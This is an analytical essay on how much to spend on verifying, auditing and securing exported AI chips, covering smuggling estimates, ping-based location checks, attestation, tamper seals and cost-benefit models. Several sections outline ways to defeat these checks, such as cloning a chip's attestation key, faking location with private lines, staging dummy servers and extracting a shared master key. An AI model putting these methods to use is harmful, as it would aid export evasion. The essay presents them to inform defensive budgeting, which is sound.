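# How much to spend on verification, audits and security for AI chips

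## What is being checked and what the money buys

AI chips, also called accelerators, are processors built for the arithmetic of training and running artificial intelligence. The best known are the data-center graphics processors (GPUs) made by the American company Nvidia. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the rules, needs to know whether chips sold abroad stay with permitted users in permitted countries. Chip sellers have commercial reasons to want the same information, and the parties to any future AI treaty would need it too. Verification is any process that tests whether a claim about chips is true. How much to spend on it, and on making chips harder to tamper with, depends on the losses each prevents.

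The standard case for governing AI through its hardware comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Large training runs are detectable because they need thousands of specialized chips and a great deal of electricity. A seller can withhold chips, whereas anyone who holds a dataset, an algorithm or a finished model can copy it. Computing power is also easy to measure, and very few firms can make the chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates nearly all the leading-edge ones, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print their finest features. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, about half of them Nvidia's. Epoch AI also calculates that just five companies, Amazon,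 Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

Chips that are easy to count at the factory can still be smuggled afterwards. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (an H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022). Controlling chips may also become a less effective way to govern AI over time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that China is investing heavily in its own chip industry, and that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, with no single large site for an inspector to find. Those models are small by the standards of the leading laboratories, and nobody knows how far the method will scale.

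### Where, who and what for

A checker may want to know where a chip is, who uses it, or what it computes. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) organizes its survey of export checks around these three questions. The answer to one may not reveal the answers to the others. For example, a chip may sit in its licensed rack in Malaysia while a customer in another country rents it over the internet. A location check would find nothing wrong, and as of July 2026 US export rules did not directly regulate such cloud access. Location checks can catch physical diversion, which means moving a chip to a place or user that the rules forbid.

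Identifying the user is mostly paperwork done before the sale. The exporter collects the buyer's registration number and the names of its shareholders and directors, checks them against government blacklists, and looks for a forbidden owner behind a shell company. This screening can stop a bad sale, but it does not show what the buyer later does with the chips.

Use is the hardest of these to establish. A cloud provider can at least estimate how much computation a customer has consumed, and Avellar and Grunewald give the formula:

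operations = peak operations per second × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

If 2,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second run at 40% of that peak, they perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations in 30 days. They need about 145 days to reach 10²⁵, the amount of training computation above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. This calculation doesn't show what the computing was for. A surprisingly large computing bill at a biology laboratory may justify an inquiry, but some of the most worrying projects, such as weapons research, may not need an exceptional amount of computing. Ansari rates meters inside the chip, which would not depend on the provider's honesty, as still requiring research and development, so prices exist mainly for checks on location.

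### Hardware, remote checks and people

Some of the money pays for security hardware added before the chip is sold. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose an ambitious version, in which a sealed enclosure surrounds each AI chip, or a small group of them, and a second processor inside monitors everything passing in and out. If someone breaks the seal, the device wipes its secret keys. The second processor would also block the chip unless the owner installed firmware updates regularly, for example every three months.

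The chip maker pays to design and test such a safeguard once per chip design, pays for its parts once per chip, and presumably recovers both costs through the price. The data-center operator also bears a burden, because technicians cannot open a sealed enclosure to repair what is inside. The spending is also slow to take effect. Ansari cites an estimate that full on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips in use had it. Chips already in use would not have it unless engineers found a way to retrofit them.

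Continuous remote verification uses features many chips already have. In ping-based location verification, a trusted server at a known place (a "landmark") sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 3,000 kilometers in 10 milliseconds. Since the signal has to travel both ways, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometers away. Light is about a third slower in optical fiber, so the limit is roughly 1,000 kilometers if the signal went by fiber. Each landmark's measurement places the chip within a circle, and with several landmarks, the chip must be where the circles overlap.

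A slow answer proves little, since congestion or a roundabout route could explain it. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest that the regulator could assume a chip is in a forbidden location unless its timing rules that out. They worry more about unusually fast answers. A checker who converts delay to distance using the speed of ordinary internet traffic, which is much slower than light, will place a chip too close if its owner has rented a direct private line.

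Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware for location verification would have a one-time cost of under $1 million, and that the network of landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They assign both jobs to the chip makers. Nvidia has built a version of location verification. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, it is optional software that the data-center operator installs, which limits its use against an operator with something to hide. A bill before the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require location verification for exported AI chips.

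The remaining money pays people to carry out audits, which are checks of selected chips, sites or records after the fact by someone other than the operator. Inspectors visit a data center, count servers and compare serial numbers with the export records. Inspectors can be fooled, however. A 2026 US indictment accuses three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of setting out dummy servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines that had already gone to China. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check that the equipment runs and, for stronger proof, have a powered-on chip identify itself cryptographically. The cryptographic check relies on security that the chip maker paid for years earlier.

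Today the exporting government pays for inspections, and BIS makes only about 1,500 end-use checks a year across all the goods it controls. In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Aarne and Grunewald (2026) propose making importers pay instead, by requiring them to hire BIS-accredited auditors. They estimate this would cost about $2.5 million a year per million chips.

A treaty would add a different buyer, with more to buy. One scheme in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) requires special-purpose verification hardware in data centers, plus a separate data center that the parties verify jointly and that can run checks without exposing private information. The member states would presumably pay for both, directly or through a treaty body.

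| What the money buys | Who pays first | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Design and testing of a built-in safeguard | Chip maker | Once per chip design |
| Extra parts, such as a sealed enclosure | Chip maker, then the buyer through the price | Once per chip |
| Security updates, harder repairs, interruptions | Chip maker and data-center operator | Every year |
| Firmware for location checks | Chip maker | Once, with changes for new designs |
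| Landmark servers | Chip maker | Every year |
| Government inspections | Exporting government | Every year |
| Accredited private audits (proposed) | Importer, often the data-center operator | Every year |
| Treaty hardware and a joint data center (proposed) | Member states or a treaty body | Construction once, operation every year |

### Signatures, seals and alarms

Remote checks depend on attestation, in which a chip uses an internal secret key to sign a statement about its identity or state. On Nvidia's H100, the manufacturer fuses the keys into the silicon, and at start-up the chip verifies that its firmware has a valid signature. A checker then sends a new random number each time, so that a recorded answer from an earlier check won't work. The chip returns the number with a signature that only its secret key can produce, and the checker verifies the signature with the matching public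 key.

Attestation proves only that something holding the key has answered. If the owner extracts the key and copies it to another device, that device can answer every ping from the approved address while the real chip works elsewhere. Cloud customers already rely on attestation, but they usually want protection from other customers or the cloud company's own software. In export control, the suspect is the chip's owner, who also owns the building and can take the chip to a laboratory. Ansari notes that the H100's existing features do not protect the GPU's operation from physical attack.

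The two main engineering defenses against physical attack are tamper resistance and tamper evidence. O'Gara and colleagues call a measure tamper-resistant if it raises the cost of an attack beyond the budgets of some relevant attackers but not all of them, as a safe does. A tamper-evident measure, such as the foil under the cap of a medicine bottle, lets an inspector notice an attack quickly and cheaply but does not prevent it. Unlike a safe, a seal is useful only if someone checks it, so money spent on seals is wasted unless the budget also pays for inspectors.

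Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the realistic goal against states, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency seeks to detect the misuse of nuclear material but cannot make it physically impossible. A state's laboratories could probably defeat the protection on any single chip, but doing so on thousands would be implausibly expensive. The argument is persuasive for a covert adversary, a party that cheats only if it expects to stay undetected. It is much weaker for a government that has decided to break an agreement openly, since the other side would learn nothing new from a broken seal. Even then, wiping the keys when the enclosure opens helps a little, because a chip without its key can no longer answer a ping.

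Every alarm system raises some false alarms, and across many chips even a low error rate produces them often. If a safeguard raises a false alarm on one chip in 10,000 per day, a site with 2,000 chips will have one every five days on average. If each alarm halts a training job, the operator will soon want to remove the safeguard. False alarms also take up inspectors' time. Suppose 1,000 of a million chips have been diverted, and a test flags 95% of the diverted chips and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It produces 950 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in eleven is real. Few of the actual rates are public. Ansari found no published study that measures them for power monitoring, which looks for AI training in a building's electricity use.

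Detection probability is the chance that a checker finds a given violation within a stated time. If each month's checks have an independent chance *q* of finding a diverted chip, the chance of finding it within *m* months is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵐ. A monthly chance of 39% therefore gives a 95% chance within six months. Aarne and Grunewald adopt this six-month standard for a randomly chosen diverted chip, and estimate that meeting it takes about 70 inspections a month per million chips if auditors visit larger sites more often. The number of inspections needed depends on how the chips are spread over sites and on whether inspectors can tell a working server from a dummy.

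### An invented fleet

To compare costs with losses, suppose an exporting country has sold 1,000,000 accelerators to foreign buyers, who run them at 500 sites of 2,000 chips each. At $30,000 per chip, each site holds $60 million of chips and the whole fleet is worth $30 billion. Real fleets are less uniform, because data centers differ enormously in size and owners mix several generations of chips. The price is realistic, since Epoch AI gives $34,000 for an H100 at its release.

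With a million chips, one dollar per chip is a million dollars, which quickly shows which costs matter. Let *F* be the one-time cost of a safeguard, *k* its cost per chip, *N* the number of chips, *T* their years of service and *A* the annual running cost. The average cost per year, ignoring interest, is

*C* = (*F* + *kN*) / *T* + *A*

This estimate spreads one-time costs over four years of service. Firmware at $1 million comes to $0.25 million a year, and $100 of extra protective parts per chip (a made-up figure) comes to $25 million a year. Landmark servers add $5 million a year. The total is about $30 million a year, or roughly 0.1% of the fleet's purchase price. The parts account for more than four-fifths of that total.

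Even if spending on checking is a small percentage, it is worthwhile only until another dollar prevents less than a dollar of expected loss. Expected loss is the probability of each possible failure multiplied by the damage it would do, summed over the failures. Suppose that a diversion would do $1 billion of damage and has a 2% chance of happening this year. If an extra $1 million of checking lowers the chance to 1.8%, it prevents $2 million of expected loss and is worth buying. If the next $1 million lowers the chance only to 1.75%, it prevents $500,000 and is not worth buying.

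How much to spend depends on whose losses are counted. A chip maker that pays for firmware and landmark servers bears little of the damage when a diverted chip helps a foreign army, and it has already been paid for the chip. Left to itself, it will spend much less than the exporting government would want. This is a reason for the government to make checks a condition of the export license, even when the maker or importer pays for them.

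## What is lost when chips are diverted or their safeguards fail

A government that makes checks a condition of an export license needs an estimate of the damage they prevent. Suppose the operator of one site in the invented fleet sells its 2,000 H100 chips to a forbidden buyer in China. The table shows five ways to value the loss. Every row covers the same chips, so adding the rows would count the chips several times.

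| Measure | Loss from one site of 2,000 chips | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | $60 million | What an operator should pay to avoid disabled or idle chips |
| Black-market premium | $30–60 million | How large a penalty must be to deter smugglers |
| Computing power gained | 2,000 H100-equivalents, about 0.04% of China's supply | Whether to spend on stopping smuggling or on closing another route |
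| Lead lost | About an hour and a half | How strict export controls should be |
| Harm from dangerous AI | Enormous damage multiplied by a small, unknown probability | How much a government or treaty body should spend on preventing catastrophes |

### The price and the smuggler's premium

The purchase price of diverted chips is a poor measure of the harm to the exporting country, because the buyer paid in full and the harm comes from who has the chips now. The price matters more when a safeguard fails by locking an honest customer's chips. If the site's chips lose their value evenly over four years, each idle day costs the operator about $41,000. The operator can weigh that loss against the false-alarm rate of any safeguard it has to install.

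Smuggled chips sell for more than the maker's price because the buyer cannot get them legally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the resale price at roughly 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price, though individual deals vary. One alleged smuggler sold about $50 million of hardware for more than $103 million, while a broker known as Mike sold $180 million of hardware for $230 million, a markup of only 28%. At 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price, a $30,000 chip brings a premium of $15,000 to $30,000. The smuggler pays for shipping, shell companies and forged papers out of that premium, and a penalty has to outweigh the remaining profit to deter smuggling.

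The premium is also a rough measure of enforcement, since it should rise when smuggling becomes harder, but ordinary scarcity can raise prices too. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that strong demand had tripled the price of servers with Nvidia's five-year-old A100 chips, to as much as $82,000.

### How many chips have reached China

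To calculate the total loss from the loss per chip, a government needs to know how many chips were smuggled, which has to be estimated. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain (diversion) and then be sold in China (resale), so Epoch AI estimated the number separately at each stage. For each estimate, it ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for every uncertain input and calculates a total, to see how widely the totals spread.

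The diversion estimate starts from cases made public by prosecutors and journalists, which total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of that computing power. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion of servers went to a front company, but they state only that $510 million of them reached China. In the Megaspeed case, Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of the chips that the Singaporean cloud company had imported. The model therefore counts between half and all of the Super Micro servers, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. It then subtracts about a fifth for inaccurate allegations and divides by the share of smuggling that becomes public. The median result is 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

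For the resale estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers in China (38 to 150 in 2024, and 20 to 200 in 2025) by the number of chips each sells in a year (204 to 12,000). It raised the top of the sales range to 40,000 for April to July 2025, when some dealers were selling far more and the United States had banned sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Some buyers arrange their own imports, so Epoch AI assumed that dealers handle about 82% of the chips and scaled up the total accordingly. This gives a median of 700,000 chips, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

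Epoch AI then averaged the two sets of results, giving more weight to diversion. Averaging narrows the interval because an overestimate in one set partly cancels an underestimate in the other. But some of the same cases appear in both sets, so their errors cancel less than they would if the sets were independent.

The most important assumption is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI uses a median of about 25% and a 90% interval of 10% to 80% (one of its footnotes gives 60% as the upper end). Its reference points were tax evasion, where about 25% is detected, and corporate fraud, where 33% is. Smuggled chips count as detected if they eventually appear in an indictment or a news report, perhaps years later when investigators go through a smuggler's old orders. That is much easier than finding a diverted chip within six months.

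A simplified version of the diversion estimate divides known smuggling by the share of smuggling that is detected, so the smaller that share, the larger the estimated total. Known smuggling comes to about 153,000 H100-equivalents, using the middle of Epoch AI's range for both large cases and reducing all the figures by a fifth to allow for inaccuracy.

| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total, in H100-equivalents |
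|---|---|
| 80% | 190,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 10% | 1,530,000 |

Megaspeed affects the total far more than any other input. Dropping it from the list would lower the 25% figure from 610,000 to about 430,000. Leaving it out could turn out to be right, since Nvidia later said it had found "substantially" all of the missing chips. But *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) also reports that two of the eight data center operators Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

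Two earlier estimates are lower but overlap with Epoch AI's. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put the number for 2024 at 140,000 chips, with a 90% interval of about 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* started from that figure, counted each chip as one H100-equivalent, and added 312,000 for 2025, for a total of 452,000 with an interval of 194,000 to 1.3 million.

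Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 differs partly because of the kind of chip it assumes. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates 30% more chips than ChinaTalk but 54% more computing power, because it assumes about half were Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. One of these, the B200, has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100. The agreement between the three estimates is weak evidence that they are right, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS number and Epoch AI used the CNAS method for its resale estimate.

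### What the autumn of 2026 added

The figures that came out in autumn 2026 are much further apart. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that recent court cases involved less than half a percent of its products, and called this "a drop in the bucket". But court cases cover only the smuggling that prosecutors have found. If they represent a quarter of the total, the full share would be less than 2%, which could still be not far from Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips were about 3% of the world's AI computing power. On December 3, Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang told a Senate committee that he believes smugglers are moving computers containing Nvidia chips, according to The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*.

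The highest figure comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this to 1.5 million chips if all of them are B200s, or 2.1 million if all are H200s, which use less power. That is between 2.1 and 3.75 million H100-equivalents, or three to six times Epoch AI's median. Some of the gap exists because SemiAnalysis's estimate covers most of an additional year of smuggling. SemiAnalysis also did not publish how it converted chips to power, and if its figure includes power for cooling and networking, the number of chips is lower.

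Another allegation, published by the news site The Information, is that a single network moved about 240,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $7.5 billion into China. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* notes that Reuters could not verify it. Even if the allegation is true, it may not change the estimated total. The chips may belong to the three-quarters that Epoch AI already assumed to be hidden, in which case only the detected share would rise. ChinaTalk instead treated the Super Micro indictment as a reason to raise its lower bound, and its median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000.

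Customs statistics can point to smuggling even when no smuggler is caught. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At $30,000 a chip, the $3.2 billion gap would equal about 107,000 chips, nearly a quarter of the 466,000 that Epoch AI estimates for those years. Differences in how countries record goods that pass through a third port could explain some of the gap, but its size on a single route makes it unlikely that smuggling is trivial.

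Records of individual shipments show far less. The nonprofit C4ADS searched procurement and trade records and found 56 chips worth $1.7 million going to Chinese universities and research institutes over about half a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. C4ADS traced another $13.4 million worth through Southeast Asia over four years. Both figures are minimums, because it counted only shipments whose records name the chip.

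For now, Epoch AI's range is the most useful for a budget because its assumptions are public and readers can change them. A government should still plan for the possibility that the upper end is too low. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says in an interview in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that it makes a big difference whether 50% or 90% of the smuggling is hidden. For the same number of known cases, the total is five times larger if 90% is hidden than if 50% is. Better checks would narrow this range, so they would be worth something even if they stopped no smuggling.

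### Computing power and months of lead

How much a rival gains from a smuggled chip depends on what it would have used instead. Chinese-made chips are a limited substitute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's, measured in computing power. Renting chips abroad has been a much better substitute. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies could use about 1 million H100-equivalents in foreign data centers, more than twice its estimate for smuggled chips. Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is about a third of the AI computing power inside China, but a little under a quarter of the total when rented chips are included.

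While renting was legal, a Chinese company that failed to buy smuggled chips could often rent similar ones in Malaysia, so stopping smugglers achieved less than the number of chips blocked would suggest. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that limits such rentals. ChinaTalk reports that a large owner of AI chips may now rent only about 800 H100s, or 200 of the most advanced Blackwell chips, to Chinese companies without a license. If the department enforces the rule, each smuggled chip will matter more, and smuggling will probably become more attractive. The rule does not apply to data centers inside the United States, so Chinese companies could rent there instead.

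Computing power can be converted, very roughly, into time. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, reports an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. It found that the United States has about 16 times China's computing power for training, which would imply a lead of about 13 months. Chinese developers recover about half of that through distillation (training their models on the outputs of American ones), which leaves 6.5 months. If every doubling of the ratio *R* between the two countries' computing power buys the same amount of time, the lead without distillation is

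lead in months = 3.25 × log₂ *R*

since 16 is four doublings. The same institute puts China's present supply at 4.6 million H100-equivalents and expects 8.8 million in 2027, according to the Russian-language article ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Taking 2,000 H100s out of 4.6 million adds about an hour and a half to the American lead. Taking out all 660,000 adds about 22 days, and taking out 2.1 million, the low end of the conversion from SemiAnalysis's figure, adds nearly three months. If distillation still recovers half of any gap, all of these numbers fall by half.

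The formula treats every chip as available for training, but companies use many chips to serve customers. It also averages computing power across the whole country, so two thousand chips in a weapons laboratory could do far more harm than an hour and a half of average lead suggests. The measure suits decisions about the controls as a whole but works badly for judging a single buyer.

A failed safeguard can affect more than one site, because an attack that works on one chip may work on every chip of the same design. If owners diverted 5% of the fleet this way, China would gain 50,000 chips, or about a day and a half of lead. The exporting government would also keep trusting location reports that were now worthless.

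Months of lead have no market price, so the government has to choose a value for them. If a month is worth $10 billion (an invented figure), the single site's hour and a half of lead is worth about $20 million, a third of what the chips cost. At $100 billion a month, it is worth $200 million. A finance ministry and a defense ministry could easily choose values that differ by a factor of ten.

### When the loss is a catastrophe

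Some people want to control AI chips mainly because they fear that advanced AI could kill many people, either because terrorists use it to design a virus or because nobody can control it. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) applies ordinary cost-benefit analysis to this fear. US agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million. For example, 100,000 people would together pay $10 million, or $100 each, to remove a risk that will kill one of them. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person.

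In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk. If they spend *x*, the chance of extinction is

δ(*x*) = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ*e*^(−α*x*)]

δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending could remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. The baseline case assumes a one-time 1% risk ten years from now, half of which spending could remove. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable risk. The baseline also values a person's remaining life at 180 years of consumption and gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade.

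Jones's estimate of how much to spend falls to 8.3% of GDP if the risk is only 0.5%, and to 5.9% if money could remove only a fifth of the risk. Giving weight to one future generation as large as the present population raises it to 29.5%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations, varying the risk from 0% to 2% and the removable share from none to all. The average estimate was 8.1% of GDP, and spending at least 1% was worthwhile in 65% of the runs. One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year (Gilson, 2026).

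In a third of the runs the best amount was zero. Jones gives an approximate condition for this:

ξ × *T* × *W* < 1

*T* is the number of years until the danger arrives, and ξ is the share of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would eliminate. *W* is the amount, in years of GDP, that people would pay to eliminate the removable risk. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. If spending were only a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and even the first dollar would be wasted.

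There is hardly any evidence on how effective the spending would be, so Jones had to choose a range. The 8.1% is best read as the result if spending has a fair chance of working. The general conclusion does not depend on concern for the far future. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes.

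### Can the expected loss be infinite?

Jones's answer is finite because his baseline limits the damage to the deaths of everyone now alive, with each life valued in money. The economist Weitzman (2009) argued in *On modeling and interpreting the economics of catastrophic climate change* that expected loss can grow without limit when nobody can confidently set such a ceiling.

The cause is a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of larger losses falls slowly. Suppose there is a 1% chance of losing at least $1 billion, and the chance halves each time the loss doubles. Losses between $1 billion and $2 billion then have a 0.5% chance and add at least $5 million to the expected loss. Losses between $2 billion and $4 billion have a 0.25% chance and also add at least $5 million, as does every further doubling. If there is no largest possible loss, the expected loss is infinite. If the chance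 instead fell to a quarter of its previous value at each doubling, each doubling would add half as much as the one before, and the expected loss would be finite.

Weitzman argued that because people have little data on extreme outcomes, they are unsure how widely outcomes vary, and that allowing for this uncertainty raises the probability they should assign to extremes. He combined this with the standard assumption that the harm from losing a unit of consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero, and called the result the "dismal theorem".

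Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters a great deal, but found that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the possible harm has no limit. Weitzman (2011) replied to his critics that he was far more committed to the basic ideas about fat-tailed uncertainty than to the technical details. Anthoff and Tol (2021) later tested the theorem on three models. Two did not support it, and the third did so only at low discount rates, which give heavy weight to the future.

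Nordhaus is more convincing than Weitzman on whether the expected loss can be infinite, at least for a government that values lives as Jones does, because both the population and the value it places on each life are finite. Weitzman's warning still applies to any estimate in which rare, enormous losses make up most of the total, since a small change in their assumed probability greatly changes the result. An infinite expected loss couldn't guide a budget anyway, because if the loss were infinite with or without the checks, subtracting one from the other wouldn't show how much the checks are worth.

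### The part of the risk that chip checks remove

By Jones's method, a 1% risk of death for 340 million Americans is a loss of $34 trillion. Only part of that sum counts as a benefit of checking chips, because most of the risk would remain even if no exported chip were diverted. An AI catastrophe could just as well begin in a licensed data center in Texas. If analysts also credited the full $34 trillion to safety research, chip checks and pandemic defenses alike, the country would pay for the same benefit three times.

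The part that counts is a product of several fractions:

value of checks = total loss × share that runs through diverted chips × share of those diversions that checks prevent × share of blocked buyers who cannot get the computing power elsewhere

Suppose that 5% of the risk involves diverted chips, that checks prevent a fifth of the diversions, and that half of the blocked buyers find no substitute. Checks then remove 0.5% of the risk, which is worth $170 billion, or $17 billion a year over a decade. If only 0.1% of the risk involves diverted chips, the value falls to $340 million a year. All these percentages are invented, and nobody has good evidence for the real ones, least of all for the share of the risk that involves diverted chips.

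Because the fractions are so uncertain, working backward from the cost is more useful. Remote checks and extra parts for the invented fleet cost about $30 million a year, or $300 million over ten years. They pay for themselves if they remove one part in 113,000 of the 1% risk. Someone who takes the risk seriously will probably accept that the first $30 million a year removes that much. The same reasoning justifies a tenfold increase only if the extra money removes more risk. A second network of landmark servers, for example, removes no additional risk if it finds the same chips as the first.

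The fractions also depend on what the checks are for. Under export controls, only diverted chips count. A treaty limiting dangerous AI everywhere would also cover the licensed data centers, so the chips it checked would account for a much larger share of the risk, and the same safeguard could be worth many times more.

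## What an attack costs the attacker

How many diversions a safeguard prevents depends on what it costs to defeat. An attacker pays part of that cost only once. This one-time cost, *K*, covers specialists, laboratory equipment, months of research and the chips ruined in experiments. The remaining cost, *c*, is what the attacker pays to apply the finished method to each chip. If the attacker gains *g* from every chip, an attack on *N* chips pays when

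*N*(*g* − *c*) > *K*

The break-even point is therefore *K* / (*g* − *c*) chips.

Suppose smugglers want diverted chips to keep reporting that they are in their licensed data center. At the low end of the black-market premium, the smugglers gain $15,000 from each $30,000 chip. If faking the location costs $50 million to develop and $2,000 per chip to apply (both invented figures), they keep $13,000 per chip and recover the development cost after about 3,850 chips. That is 0.4% of the invented fleet, or slightly less than two of its 500 sites. If they divert 50,000 chips, their profit is $600 million.

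The table shows how many chips the smugglers need to break even at other costs, with the gain still at $15,000.

| One-time cost | $2,000 per chip | $10,000 per chip | $14,000 per chip | $16,000 per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 385 | 1,000 | 5,000 | Never |
| $50 million | 3,850 | 10,000 | 50,000 | Never |
| $500 million | 38,500 | 100,000 | 500,000 | Never |

A high cost per chip protects a large fleet better than a high one-time cost does. In a fleet of a million chips, an attack that costs $500 million up front and $2,000 per chip becomes profitable once it covers 4% of the fleet. The one-time cost would have to exceed $13 billion to make an attack on the whole fleet unprofitable. If the cost per chip exceeds $15,000, smugglers lose money on every chip, so the attack is unprofitable at any scale.

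Ruined chips may account for much of the cost per chip. The $2,000 could be $650 for labor plus a 3% chance of ruining a chip that would have sold for $45,000. O'Gara and colleagues describe enclosures that would blow fuses or physically damage the chip when someone breaks in. If these enclosures destroyed 32% of the chips that smugglers opened, the cost per chip would reach $15,000.

The attacker's gain can change after the chip maker has finalized the design. Blocking other smuggling routes, for example, could raise the premium to $30,000. The break-even point in the first example would then fall to about 1,790 chips, and a cost of $16,000 per chip would no longer deter anyone. A weapons laboratory with no other source of chips might pay even more.

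### One flaw, many victims

Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, modeled thieves who find an unreported flaw in a widely used computer system and exploit it against many of the organizations that installed it. They warn that an organization is not safe just because finding a flaw costs more than a thief could take from that organization, since the combined takings from all the victims may cover the cost. A government that judged the invented fleet one site at a time would make the same mistake. Diverting one site's 2,000 chips brings in $26 million after the cost per chip, which is less than the $50 million needed to develop the method, but diverting the chips from two sites brings in $52 million, which is enough to cover it.

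A "serial thief" in their model robs one victim after another. Each theft has some chance *d* of exposing the flaw, and the maker then repairs it everywhere. Let *v* be the average value of one theft, after allowing for failed attempts and expected fines. The value of the flaw, *E*, is the value of one theft plus the chance of being able to use the flaw again:

*E* = *v* + (1 − *d*)*E*, which gives *E* = *v* / *d*

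Doubling the chance that a diversion exposes the flaw halves the flaw's value, even if the police never arrest anyone. If each site is worth $26 million and each diversion has a 25% chance of exposing the flaw, the flaw is worth $104 million, about twice what it cost to find. At 50% it is worth $52 million, which barely covers that cost. At 60% it is worth $43 million, and the smugglers would do better not to look for it.

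This protection depends on whether the flaw can be repaired. A chip maker can fix faulty firmware with an update, provided that owners install it, but it cannot rewrite circuits etched in silicon. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists the possible need to replace insecure AI chips among the main disadvantages of checks built into the chip. Replacing the whole fleet in the invented example would cost $30 billion. If the flaw were exposed, the government would at least know to send inspectors instead of trusting the chips' reports until the chips were replaced.

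Schechter and Smith's "parallel thief" attacks many victims at once, before the maker can issue a repair. Every additional victim adds to the takings but also to the risk of discovery, which the model assumes would cost the thief everything. If each site adds one percentage point to that risk, the expected takings from *n* sites are

$26 million × *n* × (1 − 0.01*n*)

The total is highest at 50 sites, where the thief has a 50% chance of keeping $1.3 billion. A flaw that the thief can exploit over a network suits this kind of attack, because opening every server would take longer and give inspectors more time to notice.

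A secret shared by many chips is especially dangerous. Suppose extracting a key costs $16,000 and smugglers gain $15,000 from each chip. If every chip has its own key, they lose $1,000 on each one. If all the chips contain the same master key, smugglers extract it once and can then imitate any chip at almost no further cost. Even if that first extraction costs $50 million, the attack breaks even at about 3,300 chips.

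Even if each chip has its own key, all chips of a design may accept any firmware update signed with the maker's private key. A thief or a bribed employee who copied that key could approve false firmware for all of them.

### The price of a flaw

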